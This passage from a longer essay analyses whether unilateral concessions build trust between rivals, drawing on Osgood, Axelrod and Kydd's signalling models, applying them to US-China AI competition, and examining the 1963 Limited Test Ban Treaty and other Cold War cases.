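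Whether patience is wise therefore depends on why the rival has failed to cooperate. Patience can resolve a misunderstanding with little sacrifice, but it encourages a rival that is testing how much it can get away with. The historical record could help show which case is more common. Osgood's patience was justified if rivals have often ignored the first few concessions and answered later ones, but mostly wasted if they have usually answered promptly or not at all. Psychologists have also compared the two strategies in laboratory games.

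AI would make two of Axelrod's conditions harder to meet. He held that an arms agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate. Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, which suggests that a government might miss violations for some time. Axelrod also assumed that the great powers would go on dealing with each other year after year. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, the owner would no longer need to fear retaliation, and both sides would know this beforehand. The contest would then have a last round, and matching the other side's moves would be much less effective. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive even AGI, there would be no last round and matching would remain possible.

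### Pay a real cost

Matching a rival's moves also makes it harder to learn what the rival wants. If a government rewards every cooperative act and punishes every hostile one, even a hostile rival has good reason to behave well for the time being, so its good behaviour reveals little. In the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a less responsive government learns more from any cooperation it receives but gets less cooperation from hostile states. The article uses British foreign policy before the First World War as its example and draws lessons for the United States and China.

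If behaviour under threat is poor evidence, a government needs some other way to learn what its rival wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a friendly state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, which gives it the payoffs of a trust dilemma, while a hostile state prefers racing alone and so has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being friendly.

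In an earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. There is reason to expect this, because both kinds of state lose equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but an untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, which a trustworthy state does not want. So there should be some steps that a trustworthy state would risk and an untrustworthy one would not.

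Suppose a friendly state gets 4 if both sides restrain themselves, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only it restrains itself. If its trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint, is p, it can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when p exceeds two-thirds. Suppose its trust is only 0.30 when it sees the rival take a conciliatory step.

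How much a rival's step raises a state's trust depends on which kinds of rival would take it. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible rivals are friendly and 70 are hostile, so trust starts at 0.30. If 90 per cent of the friendly rivals and 80 per cent of the hostile ones would take an easy step, 27 friendly and 56 hostile rivals take it, and trust rises to 27 out of 83, or 0.325. Now suppose the step requires a real sacrifice, and 90 per cent of the friendly rivals but only 20 per cent of the hostile ones would take it. Then 27 friendly and 14 hostile rivals take it, and trust rises to 27 out of 41, or 0.66, just short of the two-thirds that restraint requires.

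| Steps the rival has taken | Trust if every step is cheap | Trust if every step is costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.66 | above 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.69 | above 0.99 |

Two steps that require a real sacrifice, or fourteen that require little, are enough to make restraint worthwhile, provided each step is independent evidence. This is doubtful for the smaller steps, because a hostile state that plans to lull its rival will take the second and the thirteenth for the same reason it took the first. The steps after the first may reveal almost nothing, and trust could stay near 0.325 however many follow. Osgood compared repeated steps to hammering a nail, but the comparison holds only if each step adds to trust.

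Osgood has two answers to this. A state that keeps up a deception for years passes up years of opportunities, so a long series of small steps may be a large sacrifice even if no single step is. He also wanted the steps to vary in kind, and a government that finds it easy to fake a scientific exchange may not want to fake the closure of a base. Varied steps should come closer to independent evidence than fourteen gestures of the same sort.

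For Kydd, a sacrifice of any size builds trust only if a hostile state would mind it more than a friendly one. Publicly burning a billion dollars would prove nothing if both would mind the loss equally. A drastic step does not solve the problem either, because many friendly states may not dare to take it. Suppose 30 per cent of friendly states would take it, and 5 per cent of hostile ones. A rival that saw the step could raise its trust from 0.30 to 0.72, but the other 70 per cent of friendly states would remain under suspicion.

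A rival's inaction is also evidence. In the first example, trust in the rival falls from 0.30 to about 0.05 if it declines the costly step. Osgood's public invitations could therefore do harm. A friendly government that fails to respond because its parliament is hostile, or because it misunderstood the invitation, may seem much less trustworthy than it did before.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a two-round game and had people play it. In the second round, friendly players got $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. For hostile players, the first two amounts were swapped. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a factor from one-fifth to two, so the opening step could be much smaller or larger than the second.

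These payoffs determine how large a first step must be to show whether a player is friendly. Let t be trust, and measure the first step as a multiple of the second-round stakes. If the other player takes cooperation as proof of friendliness, a hostile player gains by faking it whenever the first step is smaller than 2t, because it gains more from betrayal later than it gives up now. A friendly player whose trust is below one-half will risk a first step of up to 2t/(1 − 2t). At a trust of one-third, therefore, first steps between two-thirds and twice the second-round stakes distinguish friendly players from hostile ones.

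That range never vanishes, so Kydd could write that friendly states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But it becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a trust of 0.10, the first step has to be between 20 and 25 per cent of the later stakes. A hostile state would gladly fake an offer of 15 per cent, and a government considering 30 per cent would be too frightened to go through with it. The model supports Osgood's view that greater distrust calls for a smaller first step, but it also sets a minimum size, which his rules do not.

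Yoder and Haynes collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was friendly (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). After the first round they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. The results followed Kydd's logic. Friendly players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the first round when it was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much as the second. Players also updated their beliefs more after a costlier move, and friendly pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

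However, the effects were much weaker than the model predicts. When the odds of a friendly partner were one-third, friendly pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Starting trust mattered considerably, contrary to Kydd's claim. Students playing for a dollar are very different from a national security council, but this was an easy test for the theory, because the players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments do not. If people struggle to reassure each other under those conditions, ministers with incomplete intelligence will probably find it harder.

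*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* defends small steps on psychological grounds close to Osgood's. It attributes many failures to cooperate to policymakers who misread an opponent's motives and dismiss its cooperative signals. It recommends step-by-step agreements, or unilateral concessions, that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much. Kydd's arithmetic suggests that a test with little at stake will also reveal little. But if the trouble is that policymakers ignore good evidence, a dozen small signals may eventually get their attention when one costly signal does not.

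The two sides also disagree about the Cold War. Kydd argues that most of the mistrust in it was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, which would mean there were few opportunities to miss. Archives can test this better than theory can. The important question is how often governments with aggressive plans made small concessions. Without that evidence, Kydd's percentages for hostile states (80 and 20 in the example) are guesses. It would also help to know whether leaders who received small concessions changed their private opinion of the other side or only claimed to in public.

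Steps that require little sacrifice are easy to find in AI. A government bent on domination wants humans to control its nuclear weapons as much as a peaceful one does, so a joint statement supporting human control is weak evidence of either side's intentions, although it may make an accident less likely. Halting a training run that a government expected to bring a decisive advantage would be a much stronger signal if its rival could observe the halt, because a state that wanted the advantage would be very reluctant to stop.

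### Keep the lead

Offensive realists, who hold that the lack of a world government forces states to compete for power, doubt that states can find a step of the right size in practice. As Yoder and Haynes explain, these realists call this a Goldilocks problem. When states feel insecure, a step large enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for a friendly state, and when they feel safe, hostile states can safely take the step too. The realists conclude that a prudent government should assume the worst about its rivals and rely on its own strength. Yoder and Haynes reject this account of rational states, because such states could not simply ignore evidence, but they found that their subjects behaved somewhat as it predicts.

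In everyday politics, the same reasoning appears as a preference for bargaining from strength. On this view, a rival that is given a concession for nothing will accept it and wait for another. It will negotiate seriously only when it has something to lose, so the state that is ahead should keep its advantage until then. Kydd asks a government to accept some risk to be believed, but supporters of this view think it should not, because the rival's aims will not change.

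Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this view to China with little qualification. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because courts and regulators would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They cite as precedents China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties.

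Like Kreps, Dodge and Hochberg think governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles. Advanced chips, the tools for making them and trained engineers are easier to control, and are concentrated in the United States and allied countries. Dodge and Hochberg would deny them to China as broadly as possible while American companies press ahead. "Going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way to maintain technical overmatch", they write.

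Dodge and Hochberg argue against a treaty, but their argument applies even more strongly to unilateral steps, since a treaty would at least require something of China. Osgood could answer that his initiator does not rely on the rival's good faith, because it takes only risks it can tolerate. Dodge and Hochberg would deny that any delay in frontier AI is a tolerable risk. Whether they are right depends on how long the American lead would last without a delay and what China could do if it caught up.

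Some of their own evidence makes the lead look hard to keep. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If Washington has trouble following its own exports, a policy of denial has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement is lax. They cite estimates that the advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think the longer figure is achievable only with stricter controls. (A note at the end of the article says that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the part containing these examples and estimates, which is a reason to check them.)

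They also say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese companies do rely heavily on American models to train their own, they also benefit when the United States races ahead, and an American pause would slow both countries to some extent. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider this possibility. Measuring how quickly Chinese models improve when they have no newer American model to learn from would settle the question.

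Axelrod warned in 1984 against trying to drive a major power into bankruptcy, because a state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight while it still can. His example was the American sanctions against Japan before Pearl Harbor. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger, but they chose to attack rather than wait while their position got worse. Broadly denying China AI inputs is milder than trying to bankrupt it, but it could also lead Beijing to expect its position to worsen with time.

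### Waiting for parity

*Before parity*, an essay published in China Books Review in April 2026, the month before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, defends American advantage more cautiously. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and had given access only to selected institutions while they repaired their systems. The essay predicts that China will play the part the Soviet Union played with nuclear weapons. On that analogy, Washington and Beijing cannot talk credibly about controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities.

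The essay recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", a strategy that avoids both racing to exploit the American advantage and cooperating too early. The United States would use the time before China catches up to establish rules that it will want once China has. Under the most important rule, a new model that clearly exceeded the state of the art by an agreed margin would not be released until defenders had had time to catch up. In return, Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever overtook the American ones. That promise might soon matter, because Anthropic's founder, whom the essay cites, thinks Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months.

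This proposal resembles GRIT more than its title suggests, because the leader would restrain itself first. But it would make further engagement depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace, whereas Osgood would have continued for a while regardless. The exchange also looks uneven by Kydd's standard, because the United States would give up something at once while China would promise restraint in a situation that had not yet arisen. A government that planned to break that promise would be just as willing to make it.

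The writer also suggests a more concrete trade. If Washington tightens its chip controls again, it could offer to test selected Chinese firms' software with Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit how much the firms could use the model. This would be a better signal than a statement of principles, since a state planning to attack Chinese software would not want to help repair it. The signal would be small, though, because the United States would keep the model and choose what to test.

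"Parity" and "pressure" are reasons for delay with opposite implications. If a rival negotiates seriously only under pressure, the leader should extend its lead to bring talks sooner. If a rival negotiates seriously only as an equal, extending the lead delays talks. The essay's Soviet analogy supports the second view, and the essay adds that China has more reason to turn to sabotage the further behind it thinks it is. Anyone who accepts that account has an argument for keeping the lead modest and using it early.

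Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also question the value of a lead. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, they argue that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence remains in place. By "restraint" they mean fewer military commitments abroad, not slower AI development. They also want looser domestic regulation so that American AI companies can grow faster. Their argument therefore weakens the case for panic about losing the lead without supporting a slowdown.

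### Beijing's reasons not to slow down

China trails the United States in the most advanced models, so the Chinese version of this view is about catching up. An equal limit on both countries would preserve the American lead. The limit would look even worse to a government that expected to close the gap within a year, because it would take effect just before that government caught up. Roussel and colleagues' model is consistent with this, since in some of its unequal cases the front-runner pauses while the laggard races.

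If China agreed to cap its training runs while Washington restricted its access to chips, it would be accepting two limits and the United States only one. A writer in China Books Review expects Beijing to treat stricter controls as a breach of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached at Busan in October 2025. Kai He recommends, among other steps, that Washington publicly state that it does not seek to contain China, which would help only if Beijing suspects that it does. A government with that suspicion could easily see an American proposal to slow down as another way to hold China back.

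Beijing may also have a somewhat different goal from Washington's. If it doubts that it can keep advanced models under political control, the essay suggests, it may put merely adequate AI into its factories and military equipment and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages. A cap on the largest training runs would then hurt China less than a limit on using AI in weapons or industry. American and Chinese officials could each sincerely offer restraint in the area where they had less to lose.

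Dodge and Hochberg attribute a more cynical motive to Beijing. They say China strongly favours AI arms control because it would slow everyone else while Chinese companies kept going. They also read Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for China to set the rules and obtain foreign technology. Neither they nor the China Books Review essay quotes a Chinese official arguing against slowing down, so both accounts are better evidence of what American strategists expect from Beijing than of what Beijing thinks.

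Both accounts start from the fact that China is behind, but they predict different behaviour. On Dodge and Hochberg's account, China should be eager to sign limits now, while on the essay's account it should avoid serious limits until it has caught up. An American offer of limits with inspections could help distinguish the two. A government that wanted limits only to cheat would welcome the limits but refuse the inspectors, while a government waiting for parity would refuse both. But a peaceful government might also refuse inspectors, for fear that they would steal its technology or report its weaknesses, so a refusal would be weaker evidence than an acceptance.

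## Whether unilateral steps produced the 1963 détente

Supporters of GRIT rest much of their case on the summer of 1963. On 10 June, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held none. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Bidgood counts this as a case of a president using Osgood's strategy to start progress on arms control.

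The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and they had other reasons to settle in the summer of 1963. Kennedy's speech deserves credit only for whatever part of the agreement those factors don't explain.

### Khrushchev's offer of December 1962

On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with the Cuban crisis over, they could deal with the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. The main obstacle was underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil.

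Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed the offer but thought it rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections might be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy pointed out that even this was a large reduction from the twelve to twenty Washington had previously insisted on, and said he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to relocate two of the stations but did not raise the number of inspections. He considered inspection unnecessary, had accepted two or three only to reach agreement, and told Kennedy, "We have made a serious step in your direction".

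Kennedy and Khrushchev each thought that he had made the last concession and that the other owed him one. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records, reports that Kennedy would have considered six inspections or even five, but the Soviet government would not go above three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

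Osgood expected negotiations to stall like this, but the letters also undermine the simple account in which Kennedy moved first. Khrushchev's offer was private and depended on a treaty, so it was not a unilateral step, yet he clearly regarded it as a sacrifice. Kennedy had also made a private concession to help end the missile crisis. He had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the United States removed the last of them in April 1963. American voters did not know about the promise, but Khrushchev could see that Kennedy had kept it.

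### From the speech to the treaty

In a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and argued that both sides had a deep interest in halting the arms race. He also pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", adding, "We will not be the first to resume" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published diplomatic record). Later writers have overstated this pledge. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023), for example, describes it as a halt to American nuclear testing until the countries could reach a treaty.

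The United States therefore remained free to test underground. The last American atmospheric test had taken place in November 1962 and the last Soviet one that December, so Kennedy gave up the option of resuming atmospheric tests rather than halting any in progress.

The Soviet government responded within days. It printed the whole speech in Pravda and Izvestia and, according to Bunn, switched off its radio jammers so that Soviet listeners could hear it on Voice of America. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered an end to strategic bomber production on 15 June. This was probably a small concession, since the Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests, without formally announcing a halt.

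On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving out underground tests, over which the talks had stalled. The three powers began negotiating in Moscow in mid-July and initialled the treaty on 25 July. The next day Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

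On 9 October Kennedy allowed American dealers to sell wheat to the Soviet Union, which had suffered a bad harvest. Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him in November, announced in January 1964 that the United States would produce less enriched uranium and shut four plutonium reactors. In April Johnson and Khrushchev announced, on the same day, further cuts in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. Both sides also reduced military spending and moved some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the governments consulted informally before each of these moves but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

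### How far the exchange followed Osgood's rules

| Date | Step | Comparison with Osgood's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev offers two or three inspections a year | A private offer that depended on a treaty |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy renounces atmospheric tests while others refrain | Public, low in risk and part of a declared policy, but conditional |
| 15 June | Khrushchev ends bomber production | A voluntary response of a different kind, as Osgood wanted |
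| 20 June | Hotline agreement | Negotiated, and under discussion before the speech |
| 5 August | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Negotiated; Osgood hoped early steps would make such treaties possible |
| 9 October | Wheat sale | A new field, as Osgood advised, but also good business for American farmers |
| January to April 1964 | Cuts in fissile material production | Public, without a treaty and more substantial, but hard for a rival to check |

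The June 1963 exchange fits Osgood's advice only in part. Kennedy announced a change of policy along with a small step, a promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and kept every weapon he needed to retaliate. Khrushchev chose his own response. But Kennedy's promise held only while other states also refrained from testing, which is closer to Axelrod's matching than to Osgood's idea of continuing even if the rival does not reciprocate. Kennedy also named the agreement he wanted, a comprehensive test ban, whereas Osgood would have left the rival free to choose its response.

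Kennedy's speech was hardly a surprise to the Soviet government. His aides had spoken informally to Soviet officials beforehand, and he announced in the speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow. The governments must have already agreed to those talks, probably through the secret messages that Burr and Montford say passed between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

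Osgood also warned that threats and conciliation undermine each other, but Kennedy mixed them within weeks. In West Berlin on 26 June, he told a crowd that anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists should come and see the city. Khrushchev still accepted the limited ban six days later. He may have discounted the speech as something a president had to say in Berlin. A government can apparently make hostile statements without its rival dismissing its friendlier ones.

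Osgood differs most from Axelrod in his rule that a side should keep taking steps when its rival does not respond. The events of 1963 do not test that rule, because Khrushchev announced a step of his own after five days. A player using tit-for-tat would have reached the same point.

Kydd's followers might say that Kennedy's pledge sacrificed too little to change Khrushchev's mind. It gave up little in weapons, but the speech carried some political risk. *John F. Kennedy at American University* (Bostdorff and Ferris 2014) describes how Kennedy's own hard-line speeches had left him little room for compromise. That March, Senator Thomas Dodd, a fellow Democrat, had warned that concessions in the test-ban talks would strengthen the enemy and "court war". A president with no interest in peace would have had little reason to take on such critics a year and a half before an election. But Kennedy's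 popularity after the missile crisis made the risk smaller than it would have been a year earlier.

### Had Kennedy read Osgood?

Bunn says that Kennedy's initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. In an earlier essay for the Belfer Center, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), he wrote that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, published the year before the speech. He cites no letter, memorandum or recollection to confirm this.

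Testimony from inside the White House suggests that Kennedy was not deliberately following GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had heard of GRIT only recently, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech itself. Clinton St. Quarterly reports Bundy's view that the president was swept up by events. Bundy's unfamiliarity with GRIT does not show that Kennedy or his speechwriter had never read about it. Ted Sorensen wrote the address, as The Eagle's *JFK Adviser Ted Sorensen recalls AU commencement speeches* (2010) records, so his papers would be a good place to look. Osgood did serve on an official arms control advisory board, but only from 1964.

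So far, nobody has shown that Kennedy was following Osgood. The exchange is still some evidence about whether such steps work, since a leader can use a strategy successfully without knowing its name. But if Kennedy had no series of steps in mind, the speed of the thaw was partly luck, and the events of that autumn are easier to understand.

### Why the exchange slowed

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had developed a similar strategy called gradualism, wrote the best-known study of the episode, *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He argued that the critics were wrong to fear that the Soviet Union would exploit American gestures. It matched them, and then began making its own. The United States now had to respond to Soviet steps or spoil the mood, a problem nobody in Washington seems to have expected.

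Etzioni gave several reasons why the process stalled by autumn. The administration thought Western hopes for more agreements were too high. Allies, above all West Germany, objected more and more strongly. The administration also did not seem to want further accommodation before the coming election. On this reading, the Soviet Union was willing to continue, but the United States, which had started the process, backed away. Osgood's rules protect a government whose partner gives too little, but they don't help one that receives more than it is politically able to return.

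Etzioni's dating needs some correction, since Bunn points out that he overlooked the steps under Johnson, and the wheat sale also came in October. The exchange slowed and changed character but did not end. The 1964 cuts are arguably closer to GRIT than the treaty was, since each government announced its own measure and neither signed anything. But they also show the limits of what either side would give up. Johnson told Congress that the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, which implies that he was cutting production the United States could spare.

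Etzioni also supported the approach he was judging. The sequence of gestures and responses he describes is good evidence that the two governments were reacting to each other. It is weaker evidence that the gestures caused the thaw, because a government that had already decided to improve relations would have responded the same way.

### What else could explain the thaw

The missile crisis is the obvious alternative explanation for the détente. It frightened both governments and, as Burr and Montford report, increased their interest in a test ban. Khrushchev tied his December offer to the crisis, which also gave Kennedy the standing to sound conciliatory. Yet the talks made no progress all winter and spring, so fear alone did not produce an agreement. It seems more likely that fear made both men receptive to a way out of the confrontation.

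China gave both sides a more specific motive. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he saw China as the most dangerous newcomer. His officials discussed military action against the Chinese programme but preferred a test ban, which would pressure Beijing or at least isolate it. The Soviet government also worried about West Germany and disliked an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies.

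Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao was also reaching a peak. While Harriman was negotiating in Moscow in July, Deng Xiaoping was there too, attacking Soviet policy on one issue after another. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to make China look like the only country refusing to cooperate. But Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, which Kennedy had told Harriman to explore, and said that China would be more restrained once it had the weapons. If the treaty was mainly a move against Beijing, we can learn little from it about how gestures build trust between rivals, since two governments can agree to embarrass a third without trusting each other.

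Years of negotiation also contributed. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, so the diplomats in Moscow did not have to invent one. That is probably why they needed less than two weeks. Horowitz, who thought talks should come before unilateral steps, could cite this as support.

The treaty's scope closely matched what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, experts from both blocs studied detection by air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five. The US Air Force already ran a worldwide detection system (National Security Archive, 2013). So neither government needed the other's permission to check whether it was secretly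 testing in the atmosphere.

Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. According to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified American history, Washington thought that seismic signals alone would leave a significant number of events unidentified, so it wanted a few on-site inspections each year. Moscow claimed that each country's own instruments were enough. The treaty avoided the dispute by permitting underground tests. Osgood asked for steps that a rival could easily check, and his supporters can fairly cite the treaty as support for that rule. Still, the simplest explanation of what the three powers agreed to ban is technical.

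But neither the detection equipment nor the draft terms can explain why agreement came in the summer of 1963, because both had been available for years. Khrushchev flatly rejected a limited ban until late spring, then accepted it in early July. By then Kennedy had publicly offered a friendlier relationship in a speech, after secret messages that prepared the way, and the Soviet quarrel with China had worsened. Khrushchev's praise for the speech suggests that it helped, but he was speaking to an American negotiator the day after the talks succeeded and may just have been polite. Minutes of what he told his colleagues in June would be better evidence. Without them, a fair guess is that the speech affected the timing and the mood, while China and the danger of war provided much of the motive.

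### The moratorium that collapsed

An earlier unilateral halt to nuclear testing had ended badly. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests on its own. Eisenhower had told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could "put [the Russians] on the spot", but the Soviet announcement put the Americans on the spot instead. In August, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report, he offered to suspend US tests for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same.

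The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through more tests in September and October 1958, then stopped for nearly three years. This halt was a more impressive example of reciprocation than anything in June 1963 because it covered every kind of test, including underground ones.

Some Americans accepted the halt because it suited the United States, which was ahead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that by the end of 1958 the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of weapon. Bethe told the acting secretary of state that American laboratories were better placed than Soviet ones to go on developing weapons during a long moratorium. Senior figures in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to keep testing to maintain the lead. Eisenhower objected that this offered no prospect except an endless arms race.

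During the halt, an honest mistake caused harm. In January 1959, after studying underground tests from late 1958, American scientists announced that far more earthquakes would be hard to distinguish from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, admitted at a White House meeting that month that the reversal would look to Moscow like a breach of faith. The Soviet scientists were right to doubt the figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

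Even so, the negotiators came close to an agreement. In the spring of 1960 they agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests, with a further moratorium on those. Only the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium remained unsettled. The leaders were to decide both in Paris, but the loss of the U-2 spy plane on 1 May ended hope of that.

Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Both he and Kennedy were under pressure from their generals to test. Kennedy ordered underground tests within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

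Nearly three years of matched restraint had not created enough trust for the moratorium to survive one serious crisis. Osgood's defenders can reply that the moratorium was an almost isolated step. Washington kept sending spy planes over Soviet territory while it was in force, and neither side built a wider policy around it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes GRIT harder to refute, because a critic could seldom find a government that had followed every rule. The collapse also shows how quickly a rival can withdraw a concession after honouring it for years. The Soviet Union must have prepared its 1961 tests while the halt was still in force, and the United States had to respond without having made similar preparations.

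### What the treaty left open

Unlike the moratorium, the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests lasted, most likely because it restricted less. Both countries could keep developing weapons through underground tests, though at greater expense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that superiority required an energetic test programme "in all environments", and their opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They agreed to support it once Kennedy accepted their conditions, which included continued testing and better means of monitoring other countries. The Office of the Historian's *August 1963* lists their statement of 12 August, which supported ratification while noting concerns.

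Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine. That counts against the 1963 détente if success is measured by the size of arsenals. The benefit to health was much clearer, because the two largest testers stopped adding to the fallout from earlier tests. A 2001 National Cancer Institute study tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

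The treaty did not stop China from testing. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France, the other nuclear power that refused to sign, tested in the atmosphere until 1974. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

Even the ban itself was imperfect, because underground tests sometimes leaked. The treaty forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The Soviet government took "debris" to mean only particles, while the American government included gases. In January 1965 a Soviet test released debris that American monitors collected in the Far East. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who denied that anything had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test in Nevada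 sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and particles from it reached Canada.

Each government could have accused the other of breaking the treaty. Newspapers reported both leaks, but the governments mostly complained in private. In 1971 a State Department official referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicize such incidents. Axelrod advised answering small violations promptly, before they add up. Washington protested but mostly let the leaks pass, and the ban on atmospheric tests survived.

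## Other unilateral steps, matched and unmatched, 1955 to 2022

The thaw of 1963 had so many causes that nobody can say how much Kennedy's first step contributed to it. Governments have taken similar steps in other decades, and rivals have sometimes ignored them. Comparing five such steps helps separate the effect of the strategy from the circumstances of summer 1963. The comparison covers what the initiator announced and gave up, whether the rival could check, what the rival did in return and how long the result lasted.

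### Soviet troops leave Austria, 1955

After the Second World War the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied part of Austria. The Soviet Union seized the oil fields near Vienna, much of the country's heavy industry and shipping, and two large banks, claiming them as German property. Ferring, in *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War*, counts about 400 meetings of the four powers over eight years to negotiate a treaty ending the occupation. In early 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still wanted to keep troops in Austria until the powers had made peace with Germany, which nobody expected soon.

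Molotov dropped that condition in February 1955. In April the Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, went to Moscow. According to the Austrian Embassy in Washington's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*, the new Soviet leadership insisted there that Austria become neutral. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May, the occupying troops left, and on 26 October the Austrian parliament passed a neutrality law.

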